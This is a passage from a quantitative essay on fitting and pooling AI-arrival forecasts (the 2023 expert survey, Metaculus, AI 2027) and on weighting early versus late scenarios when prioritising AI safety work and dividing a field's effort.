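The analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared error in probability. This measure counts a gap between 50% and 55% the same as one between 94% and 99%, although the second is a much bigger change in the odds. As a result, some curves matched two of a respondent's points but missed the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

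Adamczewski tried a different error measure, log loss, which penalises such misses much more heavily. He also tried other standard families and a flexible curve that passes through all three points. None of these changed the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. He recommends the flexible curves anyway, because they preserve the answers people gave.

This should give a planner little reassurance. A few bad fits hardly matter among thousands of respondents, but someone who fits one curve to one forecast gets the full error. Checking the combined curve as a whole is also a weak test of its first two years, and a steep leverage curve can multiply the probability in those years many times over.

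### Pooling the curves

The analysts combined the forecasts by averaging the respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median instead, so in each year half the experts are above the combined curve and half are below it.

Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for an even chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

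Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to very small and very large probabilities. It combines 1% and 10% into 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, whereas simple averages are 5.5% and 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, and many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%. Adamczewski had to replace extreme answers with milder ones before using the method, and the result depended heavily on how extreme an answer he allowed.

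The median and the mean differ most at the two ends of the curve. When asked for the probability of full automation of labour within ten years, researchers gave a mean answer of 6% and a median of zero. For high-level machine intelligence, the mean was 18% and the median was 10%. A planner who uses the median can therefore give no weight to a decade in which a sizeable minority of experts see a real chance of full automation.

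The mean is better for a planner who trusts the experts equally, because averaging the probabilities gives the same answer as averaging the plan's value across the experts. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years.

| Version of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
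|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Any single curve also hides how much the experts disagree. The middle half of Adamczewski's combined responses ranges from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. A reader of *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) objected that people who are certain of automation by 2103 don't seem like real experts, and Grilo agreed that they are probably overconfident. The same doubt applies to people who put the chance of automation in the next ten years at exactly zero.

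### Newer surveys

Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its results were still "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey. It notes that the median for high-level machine intelligence had moved 13 years closer in the year before that round. The gap between the two milestones is five times as large as that shift.

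The smaller expert panel with the 2050 median answered more recently, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's quartiles as 2039, 2050 and 2065. These dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AI has reached the specified level, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the probability at each quartile by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s.

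### Three curves from one forecast

Cook and Corlouer used a Metaculus forecast from October 2022 with quartiles of 2030, 2040 and 2072 for the arrival of AGI, or waits of about 8, 18 and 50 years. They fit a lognormal to any two points a user supplies, and they note that the three possible pairs of Metaculus quartiles give three different curves.

They don't calculate what this does to a priority weight. The figures below are new calculations of the planning date (the wait with half the weight on either side), assuming leverage is proportional to 1/*t*. Weighting by 1/*t* divides the lognormal's median by exp(σ²), as in the formula for Delaney's shortcut.

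| Points used | σ | What the curve implies for the other point | Planning date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 1.20 | 75% after 40 years, not 50 | 4.2 years |
| 25% and 75% | 1.36 | 50% after 20 years, not 18 | 3.2 years |
| 50% and 75% | 1.51 | 25% after 6.5 years, not 8 | 1.8 years |

All three curves are reasonable summaries of the forecast, but the planning date in the first is more than twice as far away as in the third.

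The third curve is fitted only to the forecast's median (2040) and 75% point (2072), not its early quartile, and gives a planning date 1.8 years away. A lognormal is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a 75% point far beyond the median also implies a higher chance of a very short wait. If the forecasters had kept their median but moved the 75% point from 2072 to 2102, they would have been more doubtful about AGI this century, yet the curve's planning date would be only seven weeks away.

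The 2023 survey gives even stranger results. The next table fits lognormals to the three versions above, with waits counted from 2023.

| Version of the survey | Planning date from the 20% and 50% points | Planning date from the 50% and 80% points |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, mean | 4.4 years | 2.3 years |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 14 years | 26 days |
| Both milestones combined, median | 25 years | 37 years |

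The version with the latest dates, full automation of labour, leads to the most urgent advice. Its 80% point is 2843, and a lognormal that stretches that far to the right must also stretch very far to the left. It can therefore assign some probability to AI arriving within a month even if no researcher in the survey thought that might happen.

### When the weight becomes infinite

Other curves can give worse results. The simplest forecast gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. With a median of 18 years, that chance is about 3.9%. AGI is about half as likely to arrive between six months and a year from now as between one year and two, but under 1/*t* leverage, we have twice as much leverage if it arrives in the earlier period. The two periods therefore get about the same weight. So does the period from three months to six, and each earlier period half as long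 as the one after it, without end. The total weight is therefore infinite, and all of it is on the immediate present.

A lognormal keeps the weight finite because, for very short waits, its probability falls faster than the leverage rises. A gamma curve does so only if the forecast is narrower than a constant yearly chance would make it. Metaculus's forecast was wider. Its upper quartile was 6.25 times as far away as its lower one, while a constant chance gives a ratio of 4.8, so a gamma curve through those two quartiles would make the weight infinite. In a pool that averages probabilities, one expert with such a curve makes the whole group's weight infinite.

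The cause is the leverage formula, which grows without limit as the wait approaches zero, even though nobody has unlimited influence over AI that arrives tomorrow. A simple fix is to make leverage proportional to 1/(t + c), which levels off for short waits. The constant *c* is the wait at which leverage has fallen to half its maximum. The table shows how much of the weight falls on the first two years. It includes a log-logistic curve, which resembles a lognormal but has fatter tails.

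| Curve for the Metaculus forecast | Chance of AGI within two years | Weight on those years, c = 0 | c = 1 year | c = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 25% and 50% points | 3.4% | 27% | 17% | 10% |
| Lognormal, 25% and 75% points | 4.5% | 37% | 24% | 14% |
| Log-logistic, 25% and 75% points | 5.9% | 71% | 33% | 19% |
| Lognormal, 50% and 75% points | 7.3% | 53% | 34% | 21% |
| Constant yearly chance, same median | 7.4% | 100% | 38% | 21% |

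The lognormal and log-logistic curves through the 25% and 75% points agree exactly at all three quartiles. Without the repair, the lognormal puts 37% of the weight on the first two years and the log-logistic puts 71%. With *c* at one year, these shares are 24% and 33%.

The repair also makes the result easier to predict. Whichever curve the planner uses, the weight on the first two years is about five times the chance that AGI arrives in them when *c* is one year, and about three times that chance when *c* is five years. The choice of curve then matters mainly because it changes that chance, which a planner can estimate directly.

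But the answer now depends on *c*, which nobody has measured. Under a constant yearly chance, the planning date is 1.2 years away if *c* is 0.1, 3.4 years if *c* is 1, and 6.7 years if *c* is 5. Levin's multipliers, which are a crude guess, imply a *c* of about 1.4 years.

The two years in the table ended in October 2024 without AGI. This hardly helps us choose between the curves, since that outcome had a probability above 92% under every curve.

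### The same problem at the far end

If planners expect to have more influence when AI comes later, or think more is at stake in a later arrival, their weights depend on the late tail of the forecast. If the value of work is proportional to the wait, the three lognormals for the Metaculus forecast have planning dates 76, 127 and 179 years away. This reverses the order for 1/*t* leverage, because the widest curve now moves furthest to the right.

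If the value grows by a fixed percentage each year, as invested money might, the total weight under any lognormal distribution is infinite, no matter how slow the growth is. This is because the chance of a very late arrival falls more slowly than compound growth rises. With a constant 3.9% chance of arrival each year, the total weight is finite only if growth is below 3.9%. At 3% growth, the planning date in that case is 81 years away.

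A discount rate does here what *c* does for short waits. With 3% growth and the 2% discount that Cook and Corlouer use for other catastrophes, the planning date falls from 81 years to 24. Under a lognormal, however, the discount has to be at least as large as the growth. As a further safeguard, Cook and Corlouer's model caps the chance of success at 100%, no matter how much the money grows. If a forecast is multiplied by a growth rate without such a limit, the least reliable part of the forecast determines the answer.

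### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027* shows how an input's shape can affect the early tail. It estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model first estimated when AI would master a set of AI research tasks, then how long the remaining progress would take. It expressed the speed of that progress as a doubling time, using a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval from half a month to 18 months.

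Peter Johnson, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that a lognormal makes extremely fast doubling far too likely, and preferred an inverse Gaussian, another right-skewed curve, with the same mean and variance. Recomputing both curves shows that Johnson was right about the extreme tail. The lognormal gives a 0.75% chance that the doubling time is under three days, about 20 times the inverse Gaussian's figure. But switching curves would not reduce the chance of a doubling time under half a month, which is 10% with the lognormal and about 12% with the inverse Gaussian.

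Johnson later revised the objection, saying that only the later of the model's two lognormal doubling times was a problem, because of its width. That doubling time had a slower mean than the earlier one but a faster median. The early arrivals in the forecast therefore came more from uncertainty about the doubling time than from an expectation that progress would speed up. In the survey, too, a wider curve produced a nearer planning date.

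*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, from the model's creators, answers a longer critique by the blogger titotal and accepts several corrections. In the simpler version of the model, which extends the trend in how long a task AI can complete, the fixes together moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The response doesn't show how much the lognormal contributed.

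Those corrections lower the break-even multiplier from 2.2 to 1.4 for a project that delivers its benefit at the end of 2027 and is worthless if a superhuman coder arrives first. A 40% boost, like the one from Levin's degree, would go from clearly too small to almost enough.

A bigger disagreement was about the shape of the trend. The simpler version gave 45% weight to a curve in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. This total doesn't depend on how long a task AI can do today. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes gives the same 50 months, which titotal considered absurd.

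The reply argues that anyone who starts from a lower level should also assume a slower first doubling. It defends the accelerating curve on the grounds that AI better than humans at everything could do tasks of any length, so growth must eventually be faster than exponential. That argument supports acceleration at some point but doesn't fix its rate. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the 50 months become 62.5, and at 5% they become 100. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that disagreement about this shape could lead to "vastly different predictions", and they preferred a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

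Early tails can also be too thin, as the same group learned from METR's report in November 2026. Someone who trims an early tail because a curve makes it too thick should check what the remaining probability is based on.

### Checking a weight before using it

A planner with three points can test several curves by fitting a lognormal to each pair, then adding one curve with a fatter early tail, such as the log-logistic. If the best option stays the same, the shape doesn't matter. Lifland and colleagues did something similar in November 2026 for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Someone considering a project that would finish in late 2027 would reach different conclusions depending on the method, even though all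 of the methods point to an early arrival.

A planner should report the share of the weight that falls on the first two years next to the probability of arrival in those years, so that readers can see how much the leverage formula has added. A 4% chance that becomes 20% of the weight may be reasonable. If it becomes 70%, the planner should be able to name the work that would have so much influence in so little time. For someone who accepts the November forecasts, with a median about a year away, the first three months are a better test.

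Asking directly how likely this AI is within two years gives a better basis for the early weight than a curve drawn through 2040 and 2072. In the Metaculus example with *c* at one year, each percentage point of early probability adds about five points to the early weight, so a planner should spend more time on this probability than on the median.

The form of the question still affects the forecast. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of 1 in some number and saw examples of other unlikely events. The effect is probably much smaller for a two-year AI forecast, since most people's answers are not so close to zero. But a planner can easily ask both how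 likely AI is by the end of 2028 and by what date it is 5% likely. If the answers don't fit on one curve, the planner should calculate the weight with each.

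## The seven calculations compared

The seven calculations favour dates from before 2029 to after 2035, but some of that spread comes from differences in how they label dates. An arrival in 2034 is "soon" for Cotton-Barratt but belongs to Forethought's middle scenario. It is later than the median of Greenblatt's early-2026 forecast but earlier than the median of Ord's.

| Case | What a date means | Factors included | Source of the numbers | Dates favoured |
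|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, *Timelines to what?* | When people make decisions | Importance and leverage, with probability inside the importance shares | Greenblatt's judgement and an adapted staff survey | Before 2029 |
| Book, Ord | When AI arrives | Probability | Ord's own forecast | None, but five-year projects stay worthwhile |
| 30th percentile, Delaney | When AI arrives | Probability, and leverage in words only | A list of reasons | Earlier than the median |
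| Soon or later, Cotton-Barratt | Arrival before or after 2035 | Probability, relevance of today's work, total work | Up to eight researchers' estimates | Before 2035 in one model, after it in the other |
| Three dates, Forethought | Automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045 | Leverage, including the value of the future | Two authors' guesses | 2–10 years away for takeover work, later for other work |
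| Funder's budget, Cook and Corlouer | When AI arrives | Probability, slope of the success curve, discount | About 40 inputs, mostly Cook's | Depends on difficulty, but spend faster than in 2022 |
| Survey curves, Adamczewski | When AI arrives | Probability | 2,778 AI researchers | None without a leverage estimate |

Only Levin weights the dates of decisions, so Levin's 44% weight on the years before 2029 isn't comparable with a 44% chance that AI arrives by then.

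The cases are also not fully independent, even though they have seven separate authors. Levin's importance shares and the reply to Ord both rely on Greenblatt's judgement. Cotton-Barratt and Delaney both commented on drafts of the Forethought note, and Ord is thanked in Cotton-Barratt's report. The only large sample in the table is the survey, which covers only probability, and every leverage figure is somebody's judgement.

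### One choice under every rule

Consider a quick option that does one unit of good whenever AI arrives, and a slow option that does *k* units if AI arrives after five years and nothing if it arrives sooner. Let *p* be the chance of arrival within five years. Let λ be how much an average early arrival counts compared with an average later one, apart from its probability. As in the comparison of Ord's book with quicker work, the options are equally good when

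k = 1 + λ × p ÷ (1 − p)

The rules differ only in the λ they supply. When λ is 1, only probability matters, and the break-even multiplier is 1.25 on Ord's forecast (*p* = 20%) and 2 on Greenblatt's (*p* = 50%).

One common choice makes leverage inversely proportional to the wait, *t*. This follows from Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns if the field does the same amount of work every year and has done little so far, because total work is then proportional to the wait. A lognormal fitted to Ord's forecast of 20% by 5 years and 50% by 12 has a σ of 1.04, close to Greenblatt's 1.03. Weighting by 1/*t* moves Greenblatt's median from 5 years to 1.7 and Ord's from 12 to 4.1. The first five years then hold 85% of the weight on Greenblatt's forecast and 58% on Ord's. Dividing 1 by the share that remains after those years gives multipliers of 1 ÷ 0.152 = 6.6 for Greenblatt and 1 ÷ 0.421 = 2.4 for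 Ord.

The table adds other rules, using the same two curves and counting from March 2026.

| How early arrivals compare with later ones | Ord | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped success curve: 10% chance of success if early, 50% if late | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Later futures worth 1.29–1.54 times as much | 1.16–1.19 | 1.65–1.78 |
| Probability alone | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Leverage 1/√t, roughly what Delaney's 30th percentile implies | 1.6 | 3.3 |
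| Levin's multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3, applied by arrival date | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Leverage 1/(t + 1) | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Leverage 1/t, and later futures worth 1.29–1.54 times as much | 1.9–2.1 | 4.6–5.3 |
| Leverage 1/t | 2.4 | 6.6 |

A slow option that is three times as good as the quick one beats it in every row under Ord's forecast, but under Greenblatt's forecast the slow option loses in every row that gives early arrivals extra leverage.

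Leverage affects the result most. On Greenblatt's forecast, changing only the leverage rule raises the multiplier from 1.36 to 6.6. Replacing Ord's forecast with Greenblatt's raises it by a factor of 1.6 under probability alone and 2.8 under 1/*t*. Accounting for the value of the future lowers it by at most 30%. Leverage also has the least evidence behind it, and even the direction of its effect is disputed. People who think early scenarios are nearly hopeless would use the top row.

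However, forecasts now differ by more than Ord's and Greenblatt's did. The middle of the November range from Lifland and colleagues is a 50% chance of arrival before 2028. If half the remaining probability falls in the following four years, *p* is 75% and the multiplier is 4 before any leverage. Switching from Ord's forecast to this one would change the multiplier more than adding 1/*t* leverage to Ord's would.

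The row for 1/(*t* + 1) is probably a better default than the one for 1/*t*. Under logarithmic returns, the number added to *t* is the work already done, measured in years at the current rate. If a field's annual work has doubled every year, that number is about one, because the earlier years' work adds up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 times the current year's. Funding for AI safety has recently grown at about that pace.

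The bonus for later futures is more doubtful. It comes from comparing Forethought's 2035 scenario with its 2027 one, but Ord puts about half of his probability after 2038, and Taylor estimates that the 2045 future is worth less than the 2027 one. The bonus disappears if each possible arrival date is given the value of the nearest of the three scenarios (2027, 2035 or 2045), since later futures are then worth 0.98 times as much as early ones on Ord's forecast and Taylor's figures.

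Delaney's shortcut, followed literally, gives no multiplier. On Greenblatt's forecast, the 30th percentile falls within five years, so the planner picks the quick option no matter how good the slow one is. On Ord's forecast, it falls later, so the planner picks the slow option even if it is only slightly better.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the slow option is worthless if AI comes early. If it keeps a share *s* of its value, the multiplier can never exceed 1/*s*. With *s* at a quarter and 1/*t* leverage, the multiplier falls from 6.6 to 2.7 on Greenblatt's forecast and from 2.4 to 1.8 on Ord's. Unfinished research could keep that much of its value if AIs continue it. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that outside researchers could arrange this without the support of AI companies' leaders, by using publicly available models that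 are nearly as good as the best. The same commenter concedes that the companies have far more computing power, and expects them to reallocate much of it once they can automate research. For a half-built political movement, *s* is probably close to zero, because AIs couldn't continue it in the same way.

### Counting the same thing twice

It is easy to count the danger of early arrival twice. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late, and a year of work removes a twentieth of the risk in either case. The work then removes 2 percentage points in the early scenario and 0.5 in the late one, so λ is 4 and the five-year option has to be 5 times as good as the quick one. This λ already includes the higher early risk, so multiplying it by the ratio of the two risks would count that danger again.

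A planner can record this fourfold difference as importance (40 against 10, with leverage equal at a twentieth) or as leverage (2 against 0.5, with importance equal). Someone who counts it twice, giving the early scenario four times the importance because it is dangerous and four times the leverage because there is more risk to remove, gets a λ of 16 instead of 4. This raises the break-even multiplier from 5 to 17.

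Levin's calculation may contain some of this error. *Timelines to what?* argues that leverage is higher early partly because the situation will become less "on fire" as people find solutions. Greenblatt gave the importance shares in conversation, and danger may well have influenced them too. If danger accounts for a factor of two in Levin's early multiplier of 3, removing it leaves 1.5. That is still above the 1.2 at which the degree ties with the job, so Levin's answer would not change.

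Neglectedness causes a similar problem. Effective altruists often judge a cause by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the three can be defined so that their units cancel:

- importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved;
- tractability is the percent solved per percent increase in resources;
- neglectedness is the percent increase in resources from one more unit.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the product is then the value of one more unit of resources, whatever the shape of the returns. Logarithmic returns follow only from the further assumption that importance and tractability stay constant as resources grow.

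The double counting happens when people use "tractable" in its everyday sense. Suppose 200 people work on early scenarios, and 1% more effort would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. One more person adds 0.5% to the effort and so cuts the risk by 0.05 points. A planner might estimate the 0.05 directly, by looking at what a particular project would achieve. That estimate already reflects how few people work on the problem, so tripling it because there are only 200 counts neglectedness twice. Cotton-Barratt's 1/*r* already measures neglectedness, so multiplying it by Levin's 3 would make the same mistake.

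Levin had made a more radical complaint in March 2025 in *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023), a running thread of short posts. Levin called neglectedness only a rough guide to tractability and proposed dropping it, because people can often judge directly what extra resources would do. For example, US politics is supposedly crowded, yet effective altruists found better ways to test political messages than the established organisations were using.

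Several readers disagreed. Michael Dickens couldn't think of any good intervention that wasn't neglected. Karthik Tadepalli replied that if many funders are ready to pay for the same project, it will happen whether or not another funder joins them, and Levin agreed that it matters whether someone else will do it. David Moss suggested that neglectedness is needed to judge broad areas, where nobody has looked at particular projects, but becomes redundant when judging specific projects.

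Moss's distinction applies well to timelines. "AI arrives in 2028" and "AI arrives in 2040" are broad areas, so someone choosing between them has to rely partly on how many people are preparing for each. Someone comparing two job offers should instead estimate what each job would change and leave neglectedness out.

### Multiplying averages

A planner who counts everything once can still get the wrong answer by averaging each factor across scenarios before multiplying. In this invented example, the two scenarios are equally likely.

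| | AI early | AI late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk removed (percentage points) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Value of a future without takeover | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The project is worth 0.30. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.25 × 0.30 = 0.375, which is 25% too high, because the project removes the most risk in the scenario where the future is worth least. A planner who used 0.375 would turn down a rival project worth 0.33 in both scenarios. The size of the error is the covariance of the two factors:

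average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

Here the covariance is −0.075. When two factors rise together, the covariance is positive and multiplying their averages gives too low a figure. Suppose the next five years hold 80% of the importance if AI comes early and 20% if it comes late, while leverage is 3 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. The averages are 50% and 2 for both the next five years and the years after, so multiplying them gives the two periods equal weight. Multiplying within each scenario first gives 1.3 for the next five years and 0.7 for the years after, a split of 65% to 35%. An option that misses the next five years then has to be 2.9 times as effective afterwards, rather than twice as effective.

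Such links are common in this subject. Forethought expects an early arrival to bring a faster takeoff, a higher risk of takeover and a less prepared world, all for related reasons. Cotton-Barratt's model multiplies the median of one set of expert estimates by the median of another. The report lists the estimates for each input separately, so a reader can't check whether the experts who expected a large field later also thought today's work less relevant to it. A survey that kept each expert's answers together would let researchers do the calculation separately for each expert.

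### One person's weight and a field's allocation

A priority weight applies to one more unit of work, so it doesn't give the share of a whole field's effort that each scenario should receive. *Timelines to what?* comes close to reading Levin's weights that way when it compares them with the AI safety field's current distribution.

With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, we can work out the best shares. Suppose a field divides a fixed budget among scenarios, and money earmarked for one is no use in another. It then wants to maximise

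Σ pₛ × log rₛ

where *pₛ* is the probability of a scenario and *rₛ* is what it receives. One more dollar is worth *pₛ* ÷ *rₛ*. If that figure is higher for one scenario than for another, moving a dollar towards it helps, so at the best allocation the figures are all equal. Each scenario's share of the budget is then the same as its probability.

The mathematics is the same as for a gambler who spreads a whole stake over the horses in each race and wants it to grow as fast as possible over many races. The gambler should bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. This result goes back to *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which relates the fastest growth of a gambler's money to the information he receives about the outcomes. Dickens's rule for his own donations has the same form, since it divides his money among possible dates in proportion to their probability.

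A scenario isn't a better target just because few people are preparing for it. If it has a 10% chance and gets 10% of the effort, its leverage is nine times that of the other scenarios combined, but it is one-ninth as likely. The two cancel, so one more worker does equally well on any scenario. Choosing one scenario over another adds value only when the field's current division of effort differs from the best one.

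Let *a* be the share of effort that goes to arrivals within five years. In the five-year test, λ is then (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*, and

k = 1 + [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − a) ÷ a]

If *a* equals *p*, the multiplier is 2 whatever the forecast is. A planner who shares the field's forecast and thinks the field has allocated its effort well can therefore use this multiplier without knowing the forecast.

People don't each need to split their time in these proportions. If they specialise, as Delaney advises, a field can put 30% of its effort into early scenarios by having three people in ten work only on those.

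### When resources arrive later

The budget isn't really fixed, since money and people that arrive in 2032 can still help with AI that arrives in 2040 but not with AI that arrives in 2029. Suppose the field can spend *R* before the early date, and a further *F* arrives afterwards. If it spends *x* on the early scenario now, the late one eventually receives R − x + F. Making the last dollar equally valuable in both gives

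x = p × (R + F), up to a maximum of R

| Chance of early arrival | F = 0 | F = R | F = 2R | F = 4R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cells show how much of today's budget should go to the early scenario. If yearly spending stays flat and each late scenario is represented by its median date, *F* is about 2.1 times *R* on Ord's forecast and equal to *R* on Greenblatt's, which gives shares of 62% and 100% respectively. The field as a whole would still divide its resources by probability, but today's workers would do most of the work on the early scenario because nobody else can.

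AI could increase *F* further by making later researchers more productive. *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares this to space travel, where a probe launched to Alpha Centauri in 2040 would probably overtake one launched in 2025. It also notes that a multi-year training run begun in 2022 would not have produced a better language model than a much shorter run begun in 2024. If AI makes each later researcher five times as productive, *F* is five times as large.

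Growth, by contrast, lowers the early share. If a dollar spent now on the late scenario becomes *g* dollars' worth of work by the time it is needed, as it might with movement building, the rule becomes x = p × (R + F ÷ g). With a 20% chance of early arrival, an *F* of 4*R* and a *g* of 10, the early share falls from 100% to 28%. Cotton-Barratt's two models give different results for the same reason.

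Uncertainty about *F* matters even more than *F*'s average size. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 20% and *F* is equally likely to be 4*R* or nothing. The average is 2*R*, for which the table gives an early-scenario share of 60%. But the best share is only about 30%, because a field that spent most of its money on the early scenario would have very little left for the late one if the new money never came. FTX's collapse shows that expected money can vanish within weeks. A field unsure of its future funding therefore has good reason to keep a large part of today's effort on late scenarios.

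### How the field divides its effort now

To use any of this, a planner needs to know the current shares, but nobody seems to have published the analysis Delaney suggested. Public grant records are sorted by funder, recipient or topic, and a topic such as interpretability or US policy can serve both early and late scenarios.

The available impressions conflict. Levin thinks the current split may be close to the DIAL weights. Ord suspects that the field may already be betting on early AI, partly because he sees many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He adds that the full portfolio is hard to know.

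Dickens, replying to Ord, thinks the field hedges badly against early AI. In his view, it does too much alignment research and too little to delay AI, even though alignment is less likely to succeed the sooner AI comes. He also says much research on other problems assumes there will be plenty of time. He has seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if time is short, and the best approach he knows of in that case is to pause AI development.

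Ord and Dickens could be classifying the same work differently. An alignment researcher who expects AI in 2028 but works on a problem that will take until 2033 counts as short-timeline effort if we go by motive, and as long-timeline effort if we go by when the work will be useful. The allocation rule depends on when the work will be useful, so Dickens could be right even if nearly everyone in the field talks about 2028.

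AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but wrongly predicted that their colleagues did. The survey is older than the latest forecasts, so these beliefs have probably changed. This mistake is still a reason to distrust anyone's impression of what the field believes, including one based on what people plead for in public.

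The missing number makes a large difference. Suppose a planner gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and Ord's impression means that 70% of effective effort goes to that scenario, Levin's 50% and Dickens's 30%. These percentages are invented, since none of the three gave one for this split. The five-year option then has to be 3.3 times as good as the quick one at 70%, 2 times at 50% and 1.4 times at 30%.

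A rough count would narrow that range. Someone could sample grants and ask the people running each project what it would have achieved if AI arrived in 2028, 2033 or 2040. Many projects would have achieved something by more than one of these dates, and they should be counted under each. Even a sample of a hundred grants could distinguish a 30% share from a 70% one, provided people were honest about how little some projects would have finished by 2028.
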